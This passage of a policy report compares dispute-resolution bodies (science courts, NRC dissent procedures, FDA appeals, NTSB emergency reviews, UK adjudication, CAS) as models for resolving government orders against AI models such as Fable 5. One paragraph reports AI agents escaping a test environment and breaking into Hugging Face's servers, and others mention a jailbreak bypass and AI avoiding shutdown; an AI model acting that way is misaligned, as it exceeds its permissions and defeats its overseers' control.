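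Lawyers and social scientists also objected that advocates try to win, whereas scientists are supposed to look for the truth. The fusion review is some evidence against this, because Decker found that the participants behaved more like scientists than lawyers and that some critics came to support a design when its advocates had convincing evidence. But the critics had been assigned their role. Conceding a point in public would be much harder for an engineer whose employer could lose its main product, or for an official whose minister had already called the product a threat to national security.

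Mazur's most discouraging lesson is that, in every trial, the side losing the political fight wanted to take part and the side winning it had to be pushed. He concluded that the controversies were mainly political and only secondarily about knowledge. In June 2026 the government had its order in force and no deadline for justifying it, so it would have had little reason to let Anthropic's experts question its own. Before Minnesota, Kantrowitz had said that the first case should be one in which "both sides genuinely seek an opportunity to be heard", but such cases are probably rare.

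Kantrowitz pointed out that the energy officials succeeded where Perpich had failed because they had enough power to impose the procedure. Congress could create similar pressure in AI disputes by providing that an order against a model lapses if the government declines to appear, and that the hearing goes ahead without a developer that stays away.

### Does a science court need judges?

Mazur eventually decided that a science court did not separate the facts from the politics. Existing knowledge could not resolve any of the claims still in dispute at the end of his trials, usually because nobody had suitable data. Similarly, a scientific panel that reviewed the health studies at Love Canal concluded that they had neither established nor ruled out long-term effects. Mazur reasoned that judges could add little in such cases, since they could only report that nobody knew. He suggested keeping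 the referee and turning the court into a form of mediation. By 1993 he no longer wanted to promote the science court outside universities.

Don Scroggin, a Washington lawyer, had already proposed something similar, which he called a conflict-clarifying conference. As Martin describes it, the two sides would submit position papers and then work with a referee on a joint document. The document would list the statements they agreed on, and each side would explain in the same terms why they could not agree on the rest. There would be no verdict, because Scroggin thought a scientific fact was simply something people generally agreed on.

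Mediation would be cheaper and would largely answer the charge of authoritarianism, but it is less suited to a government in a hurry. Martin points out that scientists can wait indefinitely for the right answer, whereas officials often need a provisional one by a certain date. A finding that the evidence is inconclusive can also settle a dispute, because the side that bears the burden of proof then loses. Without a neutral judge to make that finding, a government that bears the burden can keep insisting that it has proved its case.

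### Later versions, with and without judges

Jurs went in the opposite direction from Mazur and proposed a real court. Since a 1993 Supreme Court decision, American trial judges have had to assess whether expert evidence is scientifically reliable, and Jurs cites research suggesting that many lack the skills to do it. His Court of Scientific Jurisdiction would be a federal court in Washington whose judges had experience in science or engineering and heard cases in or near their own fields. Their written decisions would distinguish agreed facts, disputed facts, conclusions, and questions the data could not resolve, much as Kantrowitz had wanted. Unlike Kantrowitz's court, it would issue binding judgments.

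The science court Jurs proposes would not have helped Anthropic. He limits it to lawsuits between parties from different states or countries, and leaves cases within an agency's area of responsibility to other courts. He argues that expert judges would work faster than generalists but sets no deadline. He also keeps juries and the normal federal rules of procedure, which makes a ruling within two months unlikely.

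In 2017 Steven Koonin, a physicist who had worked in President Obama's Energy Department, revived the idea of a public contest between scientists. He proposed that a "red team" critique a major climate assessment, that a "blue team" answer it, and that the exchange continue in public. Scott Pruitt, who ran the Environmental Protection Agency under President Trump, took up the plan, but the White House stopped it before any exercise took place. Many climate scientists opposed it, arguing that peer review already tested their work and that a staged debate would make a small minority look like half the field.

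Pruitt's request is an exception to Mazur's pattern, because he was already winning the policy fight when he asked for the debate. But his side was losing among scientists, so it had something to gain from a contest on equal terms. His agency might also have chosen the teams. A party that organises the debate can even leave out the opposition. In 2025 the Energy Department recruited five scientists critical of the mainstream view, including Koonin, to write a report on climate change without a blue team. More than 85 other scientists published a rebuttal. Environmental groups sued under the Federal Advisory Committee Act, and the department disbanded its group that September.

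In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute, an American research group, tried structured disagreement without judges. It brought together 22 people who disagreed about whether AI would cause a catastrophe such as human extinction by 2100. The worried group, all specialists, put the probability at 20%, while the sceptics, mostly generalists with a good forecasting record, put it at 0.12%. Over several weeks they read background material, discussed it and looked for "cruxes", questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers would most change their minds. One was whether independent evaluators would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down.

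Neither group of forecasters moved much towards the other. Resolving even one of the best cruxes would, on average, have closed only about 5% of the gap between them. In Mazur's experience, by contrast, disagreement shrank when experts compared their claims. But the forecasters were arguing about the rest of the century, and they differed in their general expectations of how quickly the world changes. Disputes about what one model can do this month ought to be easier to resolve.

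A later study by the same institute, published in 2025, supports that view. In it, 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 experienced forecasters estimated how AI would affect the risk of a man-made epidemic. The median specialist put the annual risk of an epidemic that killed more than 100,000 people at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. Most expected AI to reach that level after 2030. When researchers ran the test, they found that a model already on the market had probably done so. More discussion among the specialists would not have produced that answer.

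### When the missing data can be produced

Mazur's argument for dropping the judges holds only if the missing data remain unavailable. To settle the power-line dispute, researchers would have had to compare people exposed for five years with unexposed people. But testers can try another few hundred attacks on an AI model in days, and trying the Fable 5 bypass on harder tasks would not have required waiting years for results.

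The 1976 procedure did not provide for such a test, since the judges could only suggest research in their final report. A version for AI would pause after the two sides exchanged claims, have testers examine the claims still in dispute, and resume with the results. If the two sides had agreed beforehand on the test and on what result would prove the claim, they might not need a judge to interpret the result.

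The government and the developer would probably need a judge to settle the terms of the test. The government would want the hardest targets and the most skilled attackers, while the developer would want ordinary users and a comparison with every competing model. A mediator can suggest a compromise but can't impose one, and the side that benefits from the status quo can prolong the talks indefinitely. That side was Anthropic before the order and the government during the shutdown. A judge with the power to set the test conditions and a date would remove that advantage.

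Some disputed claims would still be impossible to test. For example, experiments with Fable 5 would not show how likely foreign military intelligence services were to get hold of it. Mazur's conclusion holds for such claims, and a science court could at most report publicly that the evidence is missing.

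## How do nuclear regulators handle dissent among their own experts?

A science court would hear one official position from each side, but the experts behind each position often disagree among themselves. During the Fable 5 dispute, the public learned what CAISI's researchers thought of the safeguards only through Anthropic. Nobody outside knows whether any of them objected to the Commerce Department's order. Under a US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) procedure, an employee can put a dissent in writing, and managers must review and answer it. Until March 2026, managers aimed to answer within about six months, though they did not always do so. The target is now two to four weeks.

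### Three ways to disagree

The NRC expects staff to resolve most disagreements by talking to their supervisors or to the managers responsible for a position, with no time limit and no duty to keep records. If that fails and the position is still a draft, staff whose job is to review the draft can use the non-concurrence process (Lochbaum, 2015, *Chillin’ at the NRC*). Once the agency has adopted the position, an employee can file a differing professional opinion (DPO), a formal written dissent. The same person may try all three in turn.

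The NRC makes thousands of decisions a year, but its staff use the two formal dissent routes about ten times a year or fewer, according to Nuclear News' *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (2026). Staff may usually settle disagreements by talking, or they may doubt that a formal dissent is worth the trouble.

### From filing to appeal

NRC (2023), the directive that governs differing professional opinions (DPOs), covers technical, legal and policy questions. The dissenter fills in a form describing the agency's position, what is wrong with it, and what could happen if the agency keeps it. The dissenter also rates the issue's urgency, safety significance and complexity, and may name colleagues who could review the case. Someone who doesn't want to be identified can file through a manager, who passes on messages without revealing the dissenter's name.

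A programme manager in the NRC's enforcement office screens the form and turns away old cases without significant new information and complaints that belong elsewhere, such as allegations of misconduct. The manager may also bring the dissenter and the responsible official together to look for a quick agreement.

If the disagreement continues, a panel, normally of three people, reviews the case. If the dissenter has submitted a list of proposed panelists, one member comes from it. The chair is a senior manager or adviser, usually from an uninvolved office, and can't be the dissenter's boss or the boss's boss. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) also tries to exclude anyone who helped form the disputed position. The panel first writes a summary of the issues and asks the dissenter to agree to it, much as a science court would define the claims before hearing evidence. It then examines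 records, interviews people and, for unusual subjects, consults outside laboratories. It is supposed to ignore the dissenter's motives and qualifications.

The panel only advises, and the head of the office that issued the disputed document normally makes the decision. A dissatisfied employee can appeal to the executive director for operations, the NRC's most senior staff official, or to the commissioners if the office reports directly to them. The table shows the targets in the 2023 directive.

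| Step | Target in business days |
|---|---|
| Screen the dissent | 10 |
| Try for a quick agreement | 10 |
| Appoint the panel | 10 |
| Panel writes its report | 75 |
| Office head decides | 30 |
| Total from filing to decision | 135 |
| Employee files an appeal | 15 |
| Senior official or commissioners decide the appeal | 77 |

An employee who used every step could wait 227 business days, more than ten months, even if everyone met the targets. Meanwhile, the dissenter must carry out any work that follows from the final decision.

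When the case closes, the dissenter can ask the NRC to publish the file. The official who decided the case also decides how much to release, with a target of 10 business days. Outsiders can request the file under freedom of information law. If a published dissent concerns a document out for public comment, the agency's notice must mention the dissent.

### Earthquakes at Diablo Canyon

Michael Peck was the NRC's senior resident inspector at Diablo Canyon, a nuclear plant on the Californian coast owned by Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E). In 2008 scientists discovered the Shoreline fault close to the plant. PG&E re-examined the local geology and reported in 2011 that three nearby faults could shake the site much harder than the "safe shutdown earthquake" used in the plant's design. This is the strongest shaking after which operators must still be able to shut the reactors down safely. In his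 dissent, *Differing Professional Opinion*, Peck argued that the NRC's response to the report had not followed its own rules or the plant's licence. He wanted PG&E to seek a licence amendment.

In the 1970s, engineers had checked the plant against a large earthquake on another fault, the Hosgri. The NRC's staff reasoned that the newly studied faults would shake the plant no harder than that. Peck objected that the Hosgri analysis used less cautious methods than the licence required for the safe shutdown earthquake, so passing it did not show that the plant met the licence's requirement. The two sides disagreed more about which standard applied than about how hard the ground might shake. Developers and governments can similarly disagree about the baseline for judging an AI model.

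Peck began with a non-concurrence in 2012 and filed his DPO on 19 July 2013. NRC records show that the programme manager sent it to Eric Leeds, who ran the agency's reactor office. According to the New Times, a local newspaper, the review panel ruled against Peck. Leeds rejected the dissent in May 2014, and Peck appealed. The Associated Press revealed the DPO in August, and the NRC published its rejection of the appeal on 10 September, 418 days after Peck filed the DPO. The New Times' *SOLID GROUND* reported that PG&E released its own reassuring study within an hour of that.

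On appeal, the NRC answered that "there is more than one appropriate evaluation method", as quoted in the Santa Barbara Independent. That is a reasonable position on a hard engineering question, but it doesn't explain why the less cautious method satisfied the licence. A summary of Peck's case in the Santa Barbara Independent's *Diablo’s Former Inspector Explains* describes a loss of safety margin but no immediate or significant safety issue. In *Summary of the Diablo Canyon Differing Profession Opinion (DPO)*, Peck (2014) also accepted that the agency had considered his recommendations carefully.

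The New Times covered Peck's objections in June 2013, before he filed the DPO. A report that November also described them, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Diablo Canyon*. But the public did not learn for more than a year that he had filed a formal dissent and that the NRC was reviewing it. Peck was still working for the NRC, as an instructor, when he lost. The California Public Utilities Commission later considered him for a committee that reviews safety at Diablo Canyon, so the episode doesn't seem to have ruined his reputation.

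### A dissent that changed the agency's course

An earlier dissent had more effect, though it took almost a decade. Many reactors have steam generators with thousands of thin metal tubes that carry radioactive water. In the 1990s the NRC let some plants keep cracked tubes in service if the signal from an electrical probe stayed below a set voltage. Joram Hopenfeld, an engineer at the agency, had warned in 1991 that many weakened tubes could fail together in an accident and release radioactive material outside the containment building.

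In 2000 the NRC asked its Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards to act as the review panel. The committee concluded in 2001 that the agency could keep the voltage rule for the time being, but it found merit in several of Hopenfeld's concerns about the rule's safety, which the NRC then added to its research plans. It probably helped Hopenfeld that the reviewers came from outside the agency's staff and had no part in the original decision.

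### Do the staff trust the process?

The NRC has repeatedly examined its dissent procedure. A special panel reviewed it in 1994, and the inspector general audited it in 2000. Another special panel later reported reviewing case files and interviewing managers (NRC). In 2018 the agency studied reprisals and what it calls a chilling effect, a reasonable perception that managers suppress or punish dissent. A 2019 NRC review aimed to resolve the most common staff complaints. These efforts don't establish how common retaliation is, but the agency's decision to study it suggests that some people were worried about it.

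The 2023 directive bans retaliation and lets an employee complain to the inspector general, among others. It also lets a supervisor pursue an "unrelated" personnel action against somebody who has filed a dissent. Without that exception, poor performers could protect themselves by filing one. But a dissenter who is disciplined on other grounds may find it hard to prove that the dissent was the real reason.

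Staff morale at the NRC has fallen a long way. *Improving Nuclear Regulatory Commission Organizational Culture* (Lutz and Cole, 2025) reports that the NRC ranked first among medium-sized federal agencies as a place to work from 2007 to 2010, but 23rd of 26 in 2023. The ranking is only indirect evidence about dissent, because it measures how staff feel about their jobs, not whether they would dare to disagree.

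### Faster reviews at a shaken agency

In the ADVANCE Act of 2024, Congress told the NRC to keep any delay from a dissent in proportion to the safety issue at stake. In March 2026 the agency cut its target for a DPO from 135 business days to 11–21, and its target for a non-concurrence from 59 to 11–15. Reviewers now work on a dissent full time instead of fitting it around other duties, and a new screening tool ranks each case by safety significance. Two trial runs took an average of 7.5 business days, according to Nuclear News, but both were non-concurrences, so they don't establish that a panel can handle a case like Peck's in a month.

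Some former commissioners, managers and staff had asked for changes of this kind at a workshop in June 2025. Lutz and Cole report that they called for quicker decisions and for ways to settle a dissent without escalating it. The host, the Nuclear Innovation Alliance, promotes new reactors, but the complaint about delay is fair. Mike King, the NRC's executive director for operations, told Nuclear News that many dissents were "not all that safety significant" and that nobody wanted to spend years on them.

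The screening tool could also rank a good dissent too low, because the dispute is often about how much the issue matters. Peck's case might have ranked low, since he reported no immediate danger. A second rating from someone outside the office under challenge would be a simple safeguard.

The new targets arrived after a turbulent year. President Trump fired Christopher Hanson, a Democratic commissioner, in June 2025. Energy Central reports that senior staff left and the agency froze hiring, and it quotes Commissioner Bradley Crowell calling the agency's growing workload and tight deadlines "an unsustainable dynamic". The law firm Morgan Lewis counted an unprecedented number of senior vacancies in 2025, but says the NRC has since filled significant leadership posts and again has all five commissioners. Losing experienced staff leaves fewer qualified reviewers for the agency's panels, and employees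 who saw the president fire a commissioner may reasonably hesitate to object to his reforms.

In a letter of 18 September 2026, Senator Patty Murray and Representative Marcy Kaptur sought to find out whether experts at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission object to its current overhaul, which includes 27 sets of new rules and would loosen some limits on radiation exposure (Senate Appropriations Committee, 2026). They asked for every non-concurrence and differing professional opinion about the overhaul, along with management's responses. The request shows that written dissents can help outsiders decide what to examine, largely regardless of how the agency rules on them.

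### France puts its experts inside the regulator

France used to keep technical advice and regulatory decisions in separate bodies. The Institute for Radiological Protection and Nuclear Safety, with about 1,700 staff, assessed the evidence, and the much smaller Nuclear Safety Authority decided what operators had to do. The institute published its opinions, so outsiders could see when the authority did not follow them.

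In February 2023, the French government proposed merging the nuclear safety regulator with the separate institute that gave it technical advice. It argued that the merger would speed up decisions as France prepared to build new reactors. Unions and many scientists objected that experts would come under pressure to agree with the officials who made decisions. The National Assembly rejected the plan that spring, but parliament passed a new version in 2024, and the combined authority began work on 1 January 2025. The law requires it to distinguish the staff who assess a case from those who decide it, and to publish expert findings.

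Those rules preserve part of the old separation. But the experts now share an employer with the decision-makers, and the authority's internal rules largely determine how the separation works. A disagreement that would once have appeared as two institutions' conflicting views may now be settled in an internal meeting. France therefore needs something like the American DPO more than it did before. The merged body is too new for anyone to judge whether its experts have become less frank.

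### Eteplirsen

The FDA has a similar appeal process for its scientists, and had to use it in 2016 while patients and investors waited for a decision. Sarepta, a small company, had applied to sell eteplirsen for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a fatal muscle-wasting disease that mostly affects boys. The drug's main clinical study had only 12 patients. It was supposed to help them make dystrophin, a protein they lack, but in one set of biopsies the average level rose only from 0.16% to 0.44% of normal.

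The FDA's reviewers opposed approval, and in April an advisory panel voted 7 to 6 that the evidence did not justify even accelerated approval. Many families had come to the meeting to plead for the drug. In July, Janet Woodcock, who ran the FDA's drug centre, overruled her reviewers because she considered the small increase in dystrophin reasonably likely to help patients.

Ellis Unger, the senior official under Woodcock who had opposed approval, appealed on 18 July. A review board of FDA officials examined the dispute and reported to the commissioner, Robert Califf. Unger complained, among other things, that Woodcock had talked about Sarepta's need for capital. On 16 September Califf deferred to Woodcock's judgement, and three days later the FDA approved the drug on condition that Sarepta run a further trial.

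The appeal took 60 days, less than half the NRC's old target for a first decision. The FDA published the internal memos along with the approval, so doctors and insurers could read Unger's reasons for doubting the drug and decide for themselves. But the appeal did not give Unger a fresh ruling on the evidence, because Califf reviewed how a senior colleague had used her authority and chose not to replace her scientific judgement with his own.

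FDA scientists had more success opposing Menaflex, a knee implant, when they found allies outside the agency. Reviewers had repeatedly advised against clearing it, but their superiors did so in 2008 after pressure from members of Congress. Staff complaints and press reports led the FDA to re-examine the decision, and in 2010 it announced that the clearance had been a mistake. A federal appeals court ruled in 2014 that the agency had used the wrong procedure to withdraw it.

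### OpenAI dismisses three safety researchers

Handling dissent is harder for AI companies because the dissenter's employer also sells the product. In the best-known recent case, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment in July 2026 and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI brought in METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August.

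On 1 October the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. In its first statement, OpenAI accused them of having "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports*, 2026). The company later called this a breach of trust and denied that the dismissals had anything to do with safety concerns or speaking out.

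The researchers dispute this. Korbak wrote that the company objected to how he had communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping AI systems open to monitoring. In a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, the three wrote that he had removed sensitive details before sharing material. He believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. In the letter, the three also warned that the dismissals had made colleagues less willing to disagree openly.

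Outsiders can't tell who is right, because OpenAI has not said what information the researchers shared or which rule they broke. A company needs to control secrets, and the NRC also forbids dissenters to release protected information. But the NRC's rules specify in advance where dissenters may take an open case, including to meetings of its outside safety committee. Written permission to talk to METR, with a list of what the researchers could not share, would have made this dispute much easier to resolve.

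### What protects a dissenter at an AI company?

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is the most specific American law on this point. It protects frontier developers' employees who assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents when they report a danger or a breach of the act. They must have reasonable cause to believe that the act has been breached or that a catastrophic risk poses a specific and substantial danger to the public. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

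The protection covers reports to the state attorney general, federal authorities, and managers or certain colleagues who can investigate. It does not cover reports to an outside evaluator such as METR, so the act might not have helped Korbak even if he had told METR about a grave danger. Many worthwhile dissents also fall short of the act's threshold. An engineer who thinks a jailbreak test used too few attempts has found a weakness in the evidence but may not be able to point to a catastrophe.

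Other laws fill some of the gaps. California already has a general law protecting employees who report violations of law, and EU whistleblower rules have covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced a bill in May 2025 that would protect AI whistleblowers nationwide.

Nuclear workers also have a regulator that watches how companies treat dissent. The NRC (2026) sent a "chilling effect letter" to Holtec, a nuclear company, after inspectors found that its employees had become reluctant to raise concerns. A regulator can act on such a pattern before anyone loses a job, whereas employees who sue over retaliation have usually already lost theirs.

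### What labs and government testers could borrow

Non-concurrence suits AI developers better than the DPO does, because it comes before the decision. Before a company releases a model, it could let any safety researcher who worked on the tests refuse to endorse the safety report and attach a page of reasons. Someone other than the head of the product team would then have to answer in writing. The process would fit between two versions of a model if it met the NRC's new target of 11 to 15 business days. Company lawyers might resist because the page could become evidence in a lawsuit, and managers might choose more agreeable people to run the tests in response.

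At CAISI, a dissent procedure would let researchers object when their superiors overstate or play down a test result. If a researcher had filed a differing professional opinion (DPO) on 12 June 2026, the day of the Fable 5 shutdown, a review on the NRC's new schedule would have ended between 30 June, when the government lifted the controls, and mid-July. That is too slow to guide an emergency order, but the review would have left a record of what the government's own experts believed. The four House members who wrote to Commerce Secretary Lutnick could have requested that record.

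However, such a procedure would probably have covered only CAISI's technical assessment. Lutnick signed the order himself, and a testing centre's staff can't overrule a cabinet secretary. The NRC's process has the same limit, since its panels only advise and the agency's own leadership makes the final decision. Dissent procedures can reveal a disagreement that an institution would otherwise hide, but Anthropic would have needed a decision from someone outside the Commerce Department.

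A law could require developers and government testers to send the outside panel hearing a dispute every written dissent from their own experts about the model, along with the official reply. The panel would then learn within a day which test results those experts doubted, and could repeat those tests first.

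## Which bodies already rule on technical disputes within days or weeks?

When the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) takes away an American pilot's licence overnight, the pilot can get a prompt ruling from judges at a separate agency, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). Anthropic lacked this kind of prompt outside ruling in June 2026. British building firms and Olympic athletes also have fast tribunals. Congress could copy much of what makes these bodies quick, but they also rely on settled rules and a steady supply of similar cases, which disputes about AI models don't yet have.

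### Five days to review an emergency

The FAA certifies pilots, mechanics, airlines and repair shops. Under the U.S. Code, it must normally hear a certificate holder's answer to the charges before suspending or revoking the certificate. In an emergency it can act first, and the holder must hand over the certificate at once. The NTSB's *Practice and procedures* explains that before April 2000, the holder could not ask any administrative body to review the FAA's claim of an emergency. Congress then gave holders 48 hours to challenge that claim and the NTSB five days to rule on it.

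The NTSB decides separately, and more slowly, whether the FAA's charges are true. The table shows the 60-day limit for the whole case and the main time limits in eCFR's *Rules of Practice in Air Safety Proceedings* (2003), the online text of the regulations. The last column applies these limits to the order against Fable 5, which Anthropic received on Friday 12 June, assuming everyone used all the time allowed. Weekends and holidays, including 19 June, don't count towards the first three limits.

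| Step | Time limit | Latest date for Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Holder challenges the emergency | 2 working days after receiving the order | 16 June |
| FAA replies | 2 working days after the challenge | 18 June |
| Judge rules on the emergency | 5 working days after the challenge | 24 June |
| Judge opens the hearing on the charges | 30 days after the appeal | 16 July |
| Losing side appeals to the full Board | 2 days after the judge's decision | 20 July |
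| Board gives its final decision | 60 days after the original appeal | Mid-August |

The judge rules on the emergency from written documents, and neither side can appeal. The judge must assume that the FAA's factual allegations are true, and decides only whether safety would probably suffer if the holder kept the certificate during the case. The holder can submit evidence on that point. The NTSB's *Rules of Practice in Air Safety Proceedings* (2012) describes a case in which the FAA had revoked a pilot's certificates because he allegedly left a drug test early. The judge suspended the order after the pilot showed that he had passed a breath test and, within about three hours, a drug test that he paid for himself.

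Pilots' groups and aviation companies have long objected to the assumption that the FAA's facts are true. The Helicopter Association International asked how a review could be meaningful if the certificate holder could not challenge those facts. The NTSB kept the assumption, reasoning that its judges would examine the facts within 60 days anyway and that Congress had not meant the five-day review to replace that process. Early results supported the critics, as none of the 24 people who appealed against emergency revocations in the first six months got the order suspended, according to AVweb's *The “Hoover Dam”*.

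Even this limited review might have helped in the Fable 5 dispute. A judge can assume only the facts an order alleges, and Anthropic says Commerce Secretary Lutnick's letter gave no specifics. To defend its order, the Commerce Department would have had to write down what the jailbreak let people do.

At the later hearing, the FAA has to prove its charges, and each side can question the other's witnesses. The hearing usually lasts a day or two, according to the NTSB's *How to file Emergency Appeals*. The judge then announces the decision aloud, as NTSB judges do in about 98% of the cases they hear, according to ACUS, a federal agency that studies administrative procedure.

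The system is small. The NTSB's judges' office has three judges and spent $3.1 million in fiscal year 2025, according to the agency's *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request*. That year the office received 90 emergency appeals and closed 106, but held only 13 emergency hearings. Certificate holders waived the fast timetable in 39 cases, perhaps to have more time to prepare. Only 14 holders disputed that there was an emergency, and the NTSB doesn't report how many succeeded.

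Older figures suggest that the full Board is willing to correct its judges. AVweb's *Reviewing NTSB Appeals in 2002* reports that pilots, mechanics and other certificate holders won 15 of their 61 appeals that year, and that the FAA won about a quarter of its own. These figures cover both ordinary and emergency cases. In 2009 the Board found that the FAA had failed to support its emergency revocation of the air carrier Air Trek's certificate, and it later awarded the company its legal fees.

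### Pay now, argue later

Since 1998, either party to most British construction contracts has been able to take a dispute to an adjudicator at any time, without the other side's agreement. Before then, disputes used to drag on while small contractors went unpaid and sometimes went bankrupt. The timetable aims to have an adjudicator in place within a week. The adjudicator, often a surveyor, engineer or lawyer, must decide within 28 days of receiving the case. The party that brought the dispute can allow the adjudicator another 14 days, and any longer extension needs both sides' consent.

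The adjudicator's decision binds both sides until a judge or arbitrator decides the whole dispute afresh, so the loser has to comply immediately even if it plans to go to court. King's College London's *2022 Construction Adjudication in the United Kingdom* (2022) quotes Lord Justice Coulson, an appeal judge, who calls adjudication "the only game in town" for most construction disputes. He knows of no other compulsory system that combines a specialist's decision within 28 days with a specialist court that enforces it within weeks.

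The court will refuse to enforce a decision if the adjudicator had no authority over the dispute or treated one side unfairly, but not because the adjudicator made a mistake. In a 2000 Court of Appeal case, an adjudicator had wrongly counted money that was not yet due. The error turned a debt owed by a subcontractor, Dahl-Jensen, into an award of about £208,000 in its favour. The court upheld the decision because the adjudicator had answered the right question, even though his answer was wrong. However, it suspended the payment because Dahl-Jensen was in liquidation and probably could not have repaid it.

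Parties referred 2,264 UK construction disputes to adjudication between May 2023 and April 2024, a record and 9% more than the year before, according to Stephensons' *Construction adjudication in the UK*, a law firm's summary of King's College London research. In an earlier survey, reported in Kennedys' *The future of construction adjudication*, the most common claims were for between £125,001 and £500,000. Lawyers originally expected adjudicators to handle mostly simple disputes, but they now decide complicated, high-value ones too, according to Keating Chambers' *Construction adjudication in the UK 25 years on*. So a short deadline may suit harder disputes than its designers had in mind.

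Adjudications are private, so nobody has a complete count of how many losing parties comply or later win in court. The growing caseload suggests that claimants value the system. It is weaker evidence that respondents do, since they can't refuse to take part. Respondents complain of "ambush", in which a claimant prepares for months and leaves the other side a week or two to reply. A government could ambush a developer in the same way. To prevent this, the government should have to hand over its test records on the day it files a complaint.

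### A ruling before the race

The Court of Arbitration for Sport (CAS), based in Switzerland, has set up a temporary tribunal at every Olympic Games since 1996, according to Hall & Wilcox's *Milano Cortina 2026 Winter Olympics*. It hears disputes that arise during the Games or in the ten days before the opening ceremony, such as whether an athlete may compete. The tribunal tries to rule before the athlete's event, because a later ruling is usually of no use to the athlete.

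Under the Court of Arbitration for Sport's *Arbitration Rules applicable to the CAS ad hoc division*, CAS publishes a list of arbitrators before the Olympic Games open, all of whom must be at the Games and available at any time. When an athlete files an application, the tribunal's president picks three of them, or sometimes one. The panel calls a hearing at very short notice, usually by video or telephone, and the parties bring all their evidence and witnesses to it. The panel can order documents and appoint an expert. It should rule within 24 hours of the application and can announce the result before giving its reasons.

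The president can extend this limit in exceptional cases, and some cases take several days, according to Chambers and Partners, a legal publisher. If a question is too complicated to settle during the Games, the panel can decide part of the case, make a temporary order and send the rest to the slower CAS procedure, where the same arbitrators continue to hear it. A fast panel on AI could do the same if it had enough evidence to decide what a model can do but not how much the model adds to the tools attackers already have.

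Strict limits on which cases a fast tribunal can hear also let the parties argue about whether their case qualifies. Nayoka Clunis, a Jamaican athlete, asked for a place at the 2024 Paris Games after her national federation failed to enter her. The International Olympic Committee objected partly because the dispute had arisen before the ten-day period began, according to Hall & Wilcox's *Paris 2024*.

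Mistakes in Olympic rulings are hard to correct, because the rulings take effect immediately and Swiss courts can set them aside only on narrow grounds. At the Paris Games, the Romanian gymnastics federation challenged the bronze medal of the American gymnast Jordan Chiles. Her coach had asked for a review of her score, which the rules allowed only within one minute. After four days the panel found that the coach had been four seconds late, and Chiles lost the medal. USA Gymnastics then produced video that it said showed the coach asking in time, but CAS replied that its rules did not let it reopen the case. In January 2026 Switzerland's highest court sent the case back to CAS to consider the video.

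The panel may have got even a simple fact wrong because nobody had found the best evidence in time. Fast rulings about AI models should therefore be easy to reopen when there are new test results.

### Where the speed comes from

All of these bodies have judges available before a dispute begins. The NTSB employs its judges permanently, and British professional bodies keep lists of adjudicators they can nominate. At one Olympics, CAS had twelve arbitrators on hand for its main tribunal and six more for doping cases, according to ArbitralWomen's *The CAS Ad Hoc Division*. A standing list of perhaps a dozen specialists might be enough for AI disputes, provided they already had security clearances and someone independent of both sides chose who heard each case.

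The judges also answer narrow questions. A British adjudicator decides only the dispute described in the claimant's written notice, and an Olympic panel usually reviews one decision by one sports body. By contrast, the US government and Anthropic discussed the jailbreak, access for foreign customers and the company's conduct in the same talks. A panel could have dealt with the jailbreak first and left the rest to the negotiators.

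Deadlines work best when missing one has consequences, and the order against Fable 5 had no such deadline. British courts may refuse to enforce an adjudicator's late decision, so an adjudicator who needs more time has a strong reason to ask for it early.

Adjudicators can also decide quickly because their rulings are provisional, and a court can reconsider the dispute later with more time and evidence. This works mainly because money is easy to return, and the Court of Appeal suspended the payment to Dahl-Jensen when the money would have been hard to recover. If a ruling on an AI model is wrong, nobody can undo a resulting attack on a water system, and customers who have moved to a competitor may not come back. The first ruling on a model therefore has to be more reliable than a building adjudicator's, or the later review has to follow within weeks.

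### What AI disputes lack

NTSB judges apply regulations that specify what a pilot must do, and Olympic panels apply the rules of each sport. These rules leave room for argument, but both sides know in advance what they have to prove. No comparable rule specifies how reliable a jailbreak must be, or how much it must help an attacker, before a model is too dangerous to sell. The jailbreak severity scale that Anthropic is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft and Google could be a starting point. Until the government adopts a standard, a panel would have to invent one during its first case, and the losing side would reasonably complain that it had not known the rule.

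The panel would also have little experience to draw on. British adjudicators receive more than 2,000 disputes a year, so they can learn from their mistakes and lawyers can predict how they will rule. The NTSB builds up precedents from its emergency appeals. There may be only a few serious disputes about frontier models each year, and each new model may raise a question nobody has decided before. The panel could get more practice by also hearing smaller disputes, such as whether GPT-5.6 needed a staged release in June 2026.

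The evidence in these other fields usually exists before anyone files a case. An adjudicator can read invoices and site records, and an NTSB judge can read the results of a drug test. In a dispute about a model, the panel may first have to wait for a new test.

### Who should bear the loss while the case is pending?

Even a fast panel needs several days, and someone has to decide whether the model stays on sale in the meantime. Keeping it on sale exposes the public to a model that may be dangerous, while withdrawing it means the developer and its customers lose a model that may be safe. A simple calculation shows when a temporary restriction does more good than harm.

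Let *p* be the probability that the model is dangerous. Let *H* be the harm to expect each day if it is dangerous and stays available, and let *C* be the daily cost of withholding it if it is safe. Leaving the model on sale then costs *pH* a day on average, and withholding it costs (1 − *p*)*C*. The restriction pays when *pH* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*, which is the same as:

*p* > *C* / (*C* + *H*)

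If *C* is $10 million and *H* is $990 million, to use invented figures, the threshold is 10/1,000, or 1%. At a 2% chance of danger, leaving the model on sale costs an average of $19.8 million a day and withholding it costs $9.8 million, so the government should restrict it. At 0.5%, the averages are $4.95 million and $9.95 million, so the government should leave it on sale.

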